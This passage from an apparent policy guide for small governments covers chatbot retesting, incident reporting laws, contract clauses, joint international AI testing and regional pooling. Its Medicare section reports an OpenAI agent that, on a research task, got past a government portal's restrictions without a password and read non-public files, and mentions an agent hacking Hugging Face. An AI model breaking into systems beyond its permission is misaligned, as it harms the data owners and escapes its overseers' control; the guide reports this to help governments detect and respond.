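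NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A ministry can search free registers such as the AI Incident Database, which has a page for each affected government (*Government of Australia*, for example). These registers can list only incidents that someone has made public.

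### A small set of tests to repeat

Marenda's ministry can ask the chatbot the same questions every month and whenever the ministry is notified of a change, just as medicines regulators that rely on a foreign approval still monitor side effects at home.

It could reuse 40 questions from its first test plan: 15 about benefits near the income limit, 10 about children who need urgent care, and five each on private data, false claims and subjects outside the chatbot's job. Staff should add 20 new questions each time, in case the vendor has tuned the product to the old ones. One person can read 60 answers in about three hours.

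To allow for chance variation, staff should compare the latest run with the previous one and count only the fixed questions whose result changed. If the chatbot is really no better or worse, each of these is as likely to have improved as to have got worse. The chance that all *k* of them got worse is then:

(1/2)^k

If the chatbot had not deteriorated, each question whose result changed would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance that five such questions all got worse would then be 1/32, or about 3%. With eight such questions, the chance that at least seven got worse would be (1 + 8)/256, or about 3.5%. Either result is good evidence that the chatbot has deteriorated.

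A ministry that tests every month will get false alarms. If each run has a 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The ministry should therefore respond to an alarm by repeating the test and asking the vendor about the result. If the model gives a dangerous answer about a fever, however, the ministry should switch off the health function the same day.

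A new model needs the full trial again, because these tests are too small to justify approving it. Even if the chatbot gets all 10 urgent cases right, its true failure rate on such cases could be as high as 26%.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site held aggregate statistics, mostly for researchers. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

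The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then got around the portal's restrictions without a password and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the breach on 19 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these details from documents that the government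 tabled in parliament in November.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but Kwon said it had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information.

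This case also shows the risk of relying on partial information. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. According to A News, OpenAI said in an apology about ten days later that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word differently. An agency that gets such a notice should change any password the intruder could have reached, whatever the sender first reports.

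### What a state without an institute could have done

Australia's AI safety institute played no part in finding the breach, so Marenda's lack of an institute would have made little difference. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By contrast, Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that Hugging Face detected and investigated the attack on its own systems with help from its AI.

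Detection depends mostly on ordinary security work. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister has since asked for its data to move to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A small state can list its old websites, close those it doesn't need, keep their logs and set alerts for unusual activity. Someone should also read the security inbox every day. The Australian government advises that agencies can stay protected without access to the most advanced models, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Even so, a team of three might well miss a quiet intrusion overnight.

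Once a notice arrives, any government can ask the developer for:

- the exact times of the activity and the network addresses the agent used
- every file it read, copied or left behind, and any passwords it saw
- the other government sites its agents reached
- the deletion of copied data, after investigators have what they need
- a named contact and a date for the next update.

The government can also report the matter to its own police. Australia's federal police said they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics.

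A developer may ignore some of these requests. OpenAI wants data centres and good relations in Australia, and it gave the country an apology, a senior executive in Sydney and an offer of technical help. Marenda should expect less, but it needn't wait to be notified. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, so the ministry should search its public inboxes for missed messages, then ask each large developer whether any Marendan government site appears in its records. Developers can feasibly search their records for this, since Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

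### Whom developers must tell by law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make developers of the most capable models report certain incidents.

| Law | Incidents covered | Who gets the report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious ones, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
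| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Broadly similar ones | A state office, within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident occurred |

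None of these laws requires a developer to notify a foreign government. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other countries. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, so Marenda might not recognise a break-in at one of its own ministries.

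The Medicare breach probably would not have counted under California's definition, because it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

Australia intends to change this. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach and promised an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. The review is more cautious than some headlines suggested, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound" reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this wording creates no duty and sets no start date. The government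 plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A small state could pass a much shorter law requiring any developer with customers in the country to notify a named office within 48 hours of learning that its AI had entered a public body's systems without permission. The deadline is realistic, because Kwon said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Enforcing the law against a foreign company would be difficult, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome such rules in Australia, and companies that want to comply would know from the law which office to notify.

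### Clauses for a purchase contract

A contract can start working sooner than a law. The clauses below are this reference's own, and a local lawyer should adapt them.

1. **Notice of change.** "The vendor will give the ministry 30 days' written notice before changing the model, its settings, filters, instructions or tools, and will supply the changed product for testing during that time. It may make an urgent security fix at once and give notice within one working day. It will pass on any retirement notice from the developer within two working days."
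2. **Notice of incidents.** "Within 48 hours of learning that the product, or the model it uses, has exposed data, entered a system without permission or caused serious harm, the vendor will telephone and email the ministry's duty officer, even if the facts are incomplete. It will send updates every two working days and keep all relevant records for a year."
3. **Right to suspend.** "The ministry may switch off all or part of the service at any time to protect the public or investigate a fault. It will pay no fees for the suspended part, and may end the contract if the vendor has not corrected the fault within 30 days."
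4. **Fallback supplier.** "The vendor will keep a second model, from a different developer, ready to replace the first within five working days. The second model must pass the ministry's tests twice a year. The ministry owns its test questions, benefit rules and service records, and may take them to another vendor."

The vendor will probably resist the second clause, because it may know only what the developer tells it. The ministry should ask to see what the developer has promised the vendor about incidents. Even a strong clause covers only what the ministry buys. The agent in the Medicare case was not part of anything Services Australia had bought, so a purchase contract like this one would not have required anyone to report it.

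The fallback clause costs the most, since someone has to maintain and test a second model. It may be worth paying for because a foreign government can cut off access to a model, as the US did in June 2026 when it ordered that non-Americans be barred from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The same order could have stopped both the main model and the fallback if both were American, so the fallback should come from another country or be an open-weight model that the vendor has already downloaded. If Marenda can't afford a second model, its rural counters can serve as the fallback, provided the ministry keeps enough clerks to run them.

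## What smaller members gain from joint testing in the international network

Marenda's ministry reads foreign evaluations after others have finished them. Members of the international network can take part earlier, because they sometimes test models together. Kenya has joined two of these exercises, and its record is probably the best public evidence of what a small institute gains from them.

### The three exercises

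The joint exercises mainly give members practice in testing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third one as a way to learn about the problems of testing AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The paper doesn't name the models, so nobody can use the published scores to decide which product to buy.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
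|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A pilot using three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (language tests) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two more for cybersecurity |
| Leads, all of which ran models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
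| Others that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |
| Members with other recorded roles | None named | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

The table mostly follows the records that Adan and colleagues compiled from the published reports. Official accounts differ slightly on who led. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third lead of the July exercise, but Seah and colleagues mention only Singapore and Britain.

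In the July tests on fraud and data leaks, members took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and adapted them for agents, for instance by turning a question about how to do something harmful into an order to do it. They then translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools. Singapore's institute ran the main tests on Moonshot, its country's free testing program, and sent the records to the other institutes with a marking guide. Each institute marked the records in one to three languages, and Singapore led the analysis.

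Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The only members to run them were Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

The network doesn't seem to have held a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues found none by October 2026, and UK AISI mentioned none in its account of the network's Seoul meeting that July. But two members, Singapore and South Korea, have since done joint testing on their own. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how they tested whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday work such as customer service.

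### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues classify participants by whether they have design authority (over the tests) and infrastructure authority (over the resources the tests need), which gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya in both joint exercises |
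| Dependent innovation | The participant | Others | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The participant | The participant, wholly or partly | Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The participant | The EU's AI Office in July 2025 |

Design authority in joint testing has two levels. A participant with content authority supplies tasks, data or translations, while one with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

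Nine of the ten members took part in all three exercises, and the United States skipped the third. Singapore and Britain led all three and ran models in each. Australia ran models in the last two but led neither. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs.

Members can also change roles quickly. France, South Korea and the EU had no recorded model runs in February 2025, but all three ran models in July. South Korea repeated the agent tests at different settings and on models of different sizes. France ran the whole set on a model it hosted itself, with its own instructions for the automated judge. Japan ran tests in February but did only translation, marking and analysis in July.

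### Kenya's progress

In February 2025, Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. There is no record that it helped choose the models or the measures.

Five months later, Kenya's institute played a larger part. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools that agents needed for them. Seah and colleagues credit no other institute with writing a new set of tasks for the fraud and leak tests. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, so agents working in French or Japanese also faced scams that Kenyans had devised. This is real influence, although ten tasks are too few to measure much, since each one changes the result by ten percentage points.

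It was also a lot of work for a small team. Each language required translating 156 tasks and 132 tools, then marking two agents' attempts at every task, for a total of 312 records. The same four Kenyans appear to have contributed to both reports.

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and Adan and colleagues emphasise that the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Kenya still had some say over the scores, because the published pass rates came from human markers and its own staff marked the Kiswahili answers. But those staff had to follow Singapore's guide. For example, the guide counted partial compliance as failure, so an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question failed. That rule is sensible, but a member that only applies the rules may find it hard to change one that doesn't suit its country.

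Kenya may also have missed some of the discussion. When the network's directors met in Canada in July 2025, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members as present, all except Kenya. The department gave no reason for Kenya's absence, though the long flight may explain it.

Adan and colleagues' scheme gives Kenya's role in July the same label, "extractive collaboration", as a study in which African hospitals only supplied ultrasound scans. That seems unfair to both Kenya and Singapore. Adan and colleagues also record that Kenya's independence rose from "none" to "minimal" between the two exercises, which better describes what happened.

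### What design authority is worth without infrastructure

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects, including Kenya's two exercises. In five of the others, African researchers controlled the design but not the infrastructure. Two of those five reviewed existing tests or research without running any models. The other three, all benchmarks for African languages, reached only "partial" independence.

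Only two projects, Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti, reached "high" independence. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. SAfriSenti is a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages, which South African university researchers used to test how well models recognise the feelings in a text. The SAfriSenti researchers had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

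Adan and colleagues conclude that control of design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. This result is weak because their coding rules give only partial independence to a team that controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team that controlled only the design therefore couldn't have scored any higher. They admit that the link is partly built into their definitions, but it might be more accurate to say that it is largely built in. A stronger study would follow teams for several years and see whose work stopped when a provider withdrew its support.

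The coding also looks inconsistent in places. Adan and colleagues say they count free credits from a technology company as partial control of infrastructure, and they do so for Lelapa AI, a South African company. But they put AfroBench, which also ran on such credits, among the projects whose infrastructure others controlled. This changes how they group the projects but not the independence scores.

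The paper acknowledges other limits. Its sample of twelve projects is small, and they were chosen partly because they had enough public documents. The exercise reports may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work, so "none recorded" doesn't mean that a member did nothing. The documents also can't show whether a member chose its role or had to accept it.

Writing good tasks did not give Kenya what it would need to find out whether next year's models still fall for its ten scams: a model to test, a computer to run the test on and permission to use the material.

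### Did Kenya and Canada choose their roles?

Although Canada is rich, it did much the same work as Kenya in these exercises. It translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped with the cybersecurity results.

Canada may have preferred to focus on other work. It and Australia led the network's research agenda on risks from AI-generated content, and Canada's institute wrote the guidance on what evaluators should share. Members can evidently gain influence in the network without running models.

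Kenya may have chosen its role too, since it could offer fluent Kiswahili speakers and the other members lacked them. But the division of labour is more of a worry for Kenya than for Canada, because Canada could probably start running models if it decided to, whereas Kenya's institute has no publicly documented computing power.

South Korea is a more encouraging model for a small institute. In February 2025 it translated tests and marked the results. In July it ran its own variations of the tests, and by January 2026 it had completed a joint exercise with Singapore, for which each institute built its own testing software. Kenya couldn't expect to move as fast, though, because South Korea has far more money and engineers.

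### Is it worth taking part?

The first of three main benefits for a small member is experience. Neither exercise report documents any formal training, but people who have marked hundreds of answers and argued over the borderline ones have surely learned something about how tests go wrong. Consistent with this, Kenya's team moved from marking answers to writing tasks within five months.

Members can also point out harms that others would miss, as Kenya did, and sometimes change the testing methods. After members raised the problem that markers saw the automated judge's verdicts in February, Singapore kept those verdicts on a separate sheet in July. Vij and colleagues also credit discussions among the institutes with a new category for answers that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

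The third benefit is that members learn about testing methods early. In the July cybersecurity tests, for example, on about half of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An institute that tried each task once would have misjudged the model's ability on many of them. But ten attempts gave little more certainty than five, so a poor institute could run five and halve its testing bill.

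Such lessons can become outdated. The two models in those tests gained almost nothing from using more than one million tokens per attempt, but by spring 2026 the British institute was testing models that still improved at 100 million. The network also publishes its reports, so outsiders can learn the same lessons a few months later without translating anything.

The case against taking part is that a small member may lend its name to tests that others control. Readers who see Kenya on the cover may assume that African governments had a say in what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues argue that access without control can reproduce dependence, and that more resources on the same terms wouldn't fix this. They point out that in July the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages in which the institutes running the main tests were least able to notice mistakes.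 They accept that the records can't show whether the division of work caused the errors.

This risk is fairly small while the exercises are only practice. It would become more serious if the same methods became international standards, such as those Britain's institute is preparing for the G20 to discuss. A government might then have to accept a definition of harm that its own staff had used to mark answers but had never agreed to.

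A small institute should probably accept its first invitation to a joint test, even if the work is only translation and marking, because taking part is a way to learn that takes few resources. If the third invitation offers the same work on the same terms, the institute should consider what it would still learn by accepting.

### What to ask for before joining

The best time to negotiate is before translation starts, because the leads need native speakers and have few other ways to find them. Adan and colleagues list conditions that a joint exercise should meet, three of which matter most to a small member.

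The member should be able to run the models itself, on written terms that last beyond the exercise. If a model is open-weight, the member should ask for computing time. If it is closed, the lead will have to arrange access with the developer. It also makes sense to start with the tests that need less computing. In July, the cybersecurity strand had 119 tasks, each with ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens, for a maximum of about 3 billion tokens per model. The fraud and leak tests had 156 tasks in each language, and the main results came from a single run.

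A member with a team of four could lead the tests for one kind of harm, such as mobile-money fraud, though it couldn't have led the whole cybersecurity strand. Its role would have to include deciding how to score the tests, because otherwise it would only get to write more tasks.

A member should be free to publish its findings, including ones that the leads disagree with, and to reuse the tests. This is partly settled for the February exercise, because the network put the test questions and scoring measures on Moonshot for anyone to use. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the July tests. A member should also ask for permission to tell its ministries which model got which score, since the published reports omit this and a ministry might be about to buy one of the models.

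Smaller members can ask the leads for publication rights, model access and a leadership role. If the leads won't agree to all three, publication rights are the ones to insist on, because the leads give up almost nothing by granting them. Model access comes next, and leadership can wait until the member has enough staff for it.

States outside the network can use the same terms. The network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, so an institute might one day ask Marenda's ministry for help with Marendan. The ministry could reply:

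> We can offer two Marendan speakers for six weeks, to translate your questions and mark the answers. In return we ask for a year's access to the models you test, with enough computing time to repeat the Marendan tests ourselves. We would like to write the questions about welfare benefits and decide how to score them. We also ask to keep all the Marendan material, and to publish our findings in Marendan on the day your report comes out.

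## Regional pooling in Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa

Marenda may wait years for an invitation to a joint test, but some of its neighbours probably have the same problem. Several small governments could share the staff, money or legal powers that AI evaluation requires. Some medicines regulators already share reviews, and the European Union has a common office that supervises the most capable AI models.

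Governments that pool their efforts must agree on who chooses what to test, who interprets the results, who pays, and what happens if a member stops paying. They must also agree on who holds access to the models, because a developer grants access to a particular body on terms that may not allow that body to share it.

The hardest question is whether the pool's test results bind its members. Suppose five countries share a testing team. Just after a minister in one country announces the launch of a chatbot, the team finds that it leaks claimants' details. The minister can launch it anyway if the result isn't binding. A binding result would let officials from the other four countries stop a service in a country whose voters can't remove them.

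### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people with weapons or cyberattacks.

The office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". It can also formally request information. If the answers aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission ask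 the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on access. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law. Britain's institute, by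 comparison, relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

### Who does the testing

Published staff numbers for the AI Office vary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined and reported that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027.

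These figures probably differ because they come from different months and may not count the same jobs. By any of these counts, about 40 people work on the risks of the most advanced models for a union of 27 countries. That is far more than Marenda's three, but it may not be enough. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office has also had trouble filling senior posts. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant months later, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The post has since gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

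The office therefore hires outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender in six parts. Five cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and risks from how society uses AI. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the three-year contract on weapons. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the contractors will work out with the office how a model could contribute to harm, set thresholds, develop tests, and attack models to see how much they would help someone build a weapon.

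If the 27 member states split the cost of the whole tender equally, each would pay about €340,000, and no small state could buy specialist tests in five fields on its own for that price. The money actually comes from a common budget, to which richer members contribute more.

States outside the EU won't be able to run these tests, because the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. This protects the tests, but states that rely on them will have only the results the Commission chooses to publish.

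SecureBio, one of the weapons contractors, noted when it announced the European award that it had already won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). If the European and American testers agree about a biological risk, an official should check whether both relied on SecureBio's work before treating their findings as independent.

The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to a systemic risk. A European Commission (2025) call for members required at least four-fifths to be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries. National authorities can also ask the experts for help but may have to pay a fee, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 69*.

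### What the office has used so far

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

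The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their recent security incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report from October that cites Euronews. It had not yet found an infringement or imposed a penalty, so its strongest powers are untested. Lawyers may also dispute how far those powers extend, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could still apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

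According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an EU official has admitted that delays like the months-long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos could happen again. This case only partly tests the Commission's new powers, because most of the delay came before they took effect in August. But if the US government forbids a company to share a model, the Commission can threaten a fine or keep the model off the European market, and neither would give European testers access to it.

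### What a small EU member gains, and what it still does itself

Cyprus has about a million people. If it demanded a frontier model's source code on its own, the developer could stop serving the country and lose little revenue. As an EU member, Cyprus has a seat on the board that the AI Office consults, benefits from demands backed by a market of about 450 million people, and doesn't have to hire its own specialists in biological weapons.

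But the office mostly supervises models, not the products that ministries mostly buy. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office enforces the rules on AI systems only if the same company made the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A separate body covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest.

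If Marenda were an EU member, the AI Office would supervise the foreign model and Marenda's own authority would supervise the vendor's chatbot. Clerks would still have to check the chatbot's answers about the child allowance, and the ministry would still have to warn its hospitals. EU rules on many high-risk systems, including some used to decide who gets public benefits, won't apply until December 2027. Membership would give Marenda much better evidence about the model but almost none about how well the chatbot works in Marendan.

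### Southeast Asia's network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members and more than 660 million people. On 26 October 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The declaration left ministers to work out how to fund the network.

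Malaysia led the project after conducting feasibility studies and consulting the other members, according to Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. A council of senior officials was to set the network's direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. He described the network's work as capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

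None of this involves testing a model, and there is no public sign that the network had tested one by late November 2026. Members were still proposing cooperation on testing that autumn. At a September meeting with China, Vietnam suggested joint research, shared risk assessment methods, and tests that account for local languages and cultures, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). In November, Malaysia also called for closer work with China on AI rules, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Such proposals are normal for a network barely a year old, but they don't give a ministry the test results it needs to decide whether to buy a chatbot.

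Singapore has most of what the network lacks, including experienced testers and a free testing program. It has also led tests in several languages as part of the global network. But its institute works for Singapore, and ASEAN can't order it to test a product for Laos. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to promote shared AI tools, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). It could use its year as chair to propose common tests in the region's languages. The poorer members should welcome that, but they would need a say in the scoring. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position as Kenya was when it scored answers using Singapore's guide.

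ASEAN's usual way of working may also limit what the network becomes. According to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Philippine trade official Allan Gepty said that AI agreements among members usually come under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers. Members also differ widely in digital maturity and institutional capacity, according to a regional study described in Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026).

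The region's banks may move sooner. In November their associations approved the next stage of a plan for common AI governance standards and agreed to hold workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once, according to the Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). Banks are a good starting point because they face similar frauds and have money to prevent them.

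Other regions would find the AI Office hard to copy for two reasons. First, a developer gives in to a regulator when losing the market would cost more than complying, and Europe has hundreds of millions of relatively rich customers. Second, the EU can make law that applies directly in every member state, and its executive can enforce that law without asking each government again. ASEAN also has hundreds of millions of people, but it cannot make or enforce law in this way. Ten countries the size of Marenda, acting together, would still have less than a tenth of the EU's population. They might get a vendor to accept better contract terms, but would have little hope of getting a frontier developer's source code.

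### What medicines regulators share

Medicines regulators in southern Africa pool their work without a powerful central body. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together under the name ZaZiBoNa, and other countries in the region have since joined.

When a company applies to several of these countries, one regulator reviews the file and another checks the review. Assessors from the participating countries then discuss the review, agree on questions for the company and make a joint recommendation. Each country still makes its own decision, so no parliament has to give up power. The procedure divides up the most skilled work and lets less experienced assessors learn from the others. But patients get the medicine only when their own regulator acts, so approval can still be slow after a quick joint review. ASEAN's medicines regulators have a similar optional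 procedure.

A new continental body takes much longer to set up. African Union leaders adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019. It came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it, and the agency appointed its first director-general only in 2025. The agency may well still be worthwhile, since medicines stay in use for decades, but an AI testing body that took six years to appoint its head would miss many generations of models.

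The Caribbean Regulatory System may be a better model for very small states. This small shared team reviews medicines for members of the Caribbean Community, mostly starting from approvals by regulators it trusts, and recommends products to national governments, which make the final decision. A similar team for AI could read system cards and foreign institutes' reports for a dozen governments. It would need no computing power or special access to AI models, and each ministry could use its own staff time for local tests.

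### Africa and Latin America

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives member states a shared account of AI's risks, which could help them agree on what to test first. Funding might come from the $60 billion Africa AI Fund that African governments proposed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, but the money would be hard to raise, and testing would have to compete with data centres and training for a share.

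The African evaluations described earlier came from researchers, companies and one national institute rather than from governments testing together. African governments that want a pooled evaluation will probably have to build it themselves. Regional economic communities may be a better place to start than the African Union, because a handful of neighbours can agree more easily than 55 states.

Kenya's institute is the obvious candidate for a hub in East Africa. People also speak Kiswahili in Tanzania and several other neighbouring countries, so a Tanzanian ministry could use many of the questions that Kenyans have written or marked. Even with its small team, the institute could offer its neighbours training and Kiswahili tests fairly soon. Before it could test models for them, it would need money for more staff and usage fees, and the neighbours would need a written promise that a change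 of government in Nairobi wouldn't end the service.

In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre has led the development of Latam-GPT, an open language model, with institutions from across the region. The people who built it and the texts used to train it could also help governments write shared tests in Spanish and Portuguese. Those tests should cover Latam-GPT too, with people who didn't help build it marking its answers.

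### Three ways to pool

The designs below are this reference's own comparison.

| | Hub institute | Shared staff | Joint purchasing with common tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | One institute tests for all the members | Officials in each country divide up the work | Members buy a similar product under one set of contract terms and tests |
| Who decides what to test | A board, though the host may dominate it | The members, in a yearly plan | The buyers, before they invite bids |
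| Who pays | The members, the host or a donor | Each member pays its own staff | Each member pays for its own use and markers |
| Who holds model access | The hub | Whichever member has an agreement | Every buyer, through its contract |
| Does a result bind members? | Only if a treaty or law makes it binding | No | Yes, if the contract lets a failed test block payment |
| Closest precedent | EU AI Office | ZaZiBoNa | The Pan American Health Organization's vaccine purchasing |
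| Main weakness | Slow to set up, and members depend on the host | One or two people leaving can end it | Covers only products that members buy |

A hub can build the most expertise, and a developer would rather deal with one institute than ten ministries. But relying on a hub carries the same risks as relying on any foreign institute. Members can reduce these risks by rotating the chair, publishing the methods and keeping the right to run their own tests.

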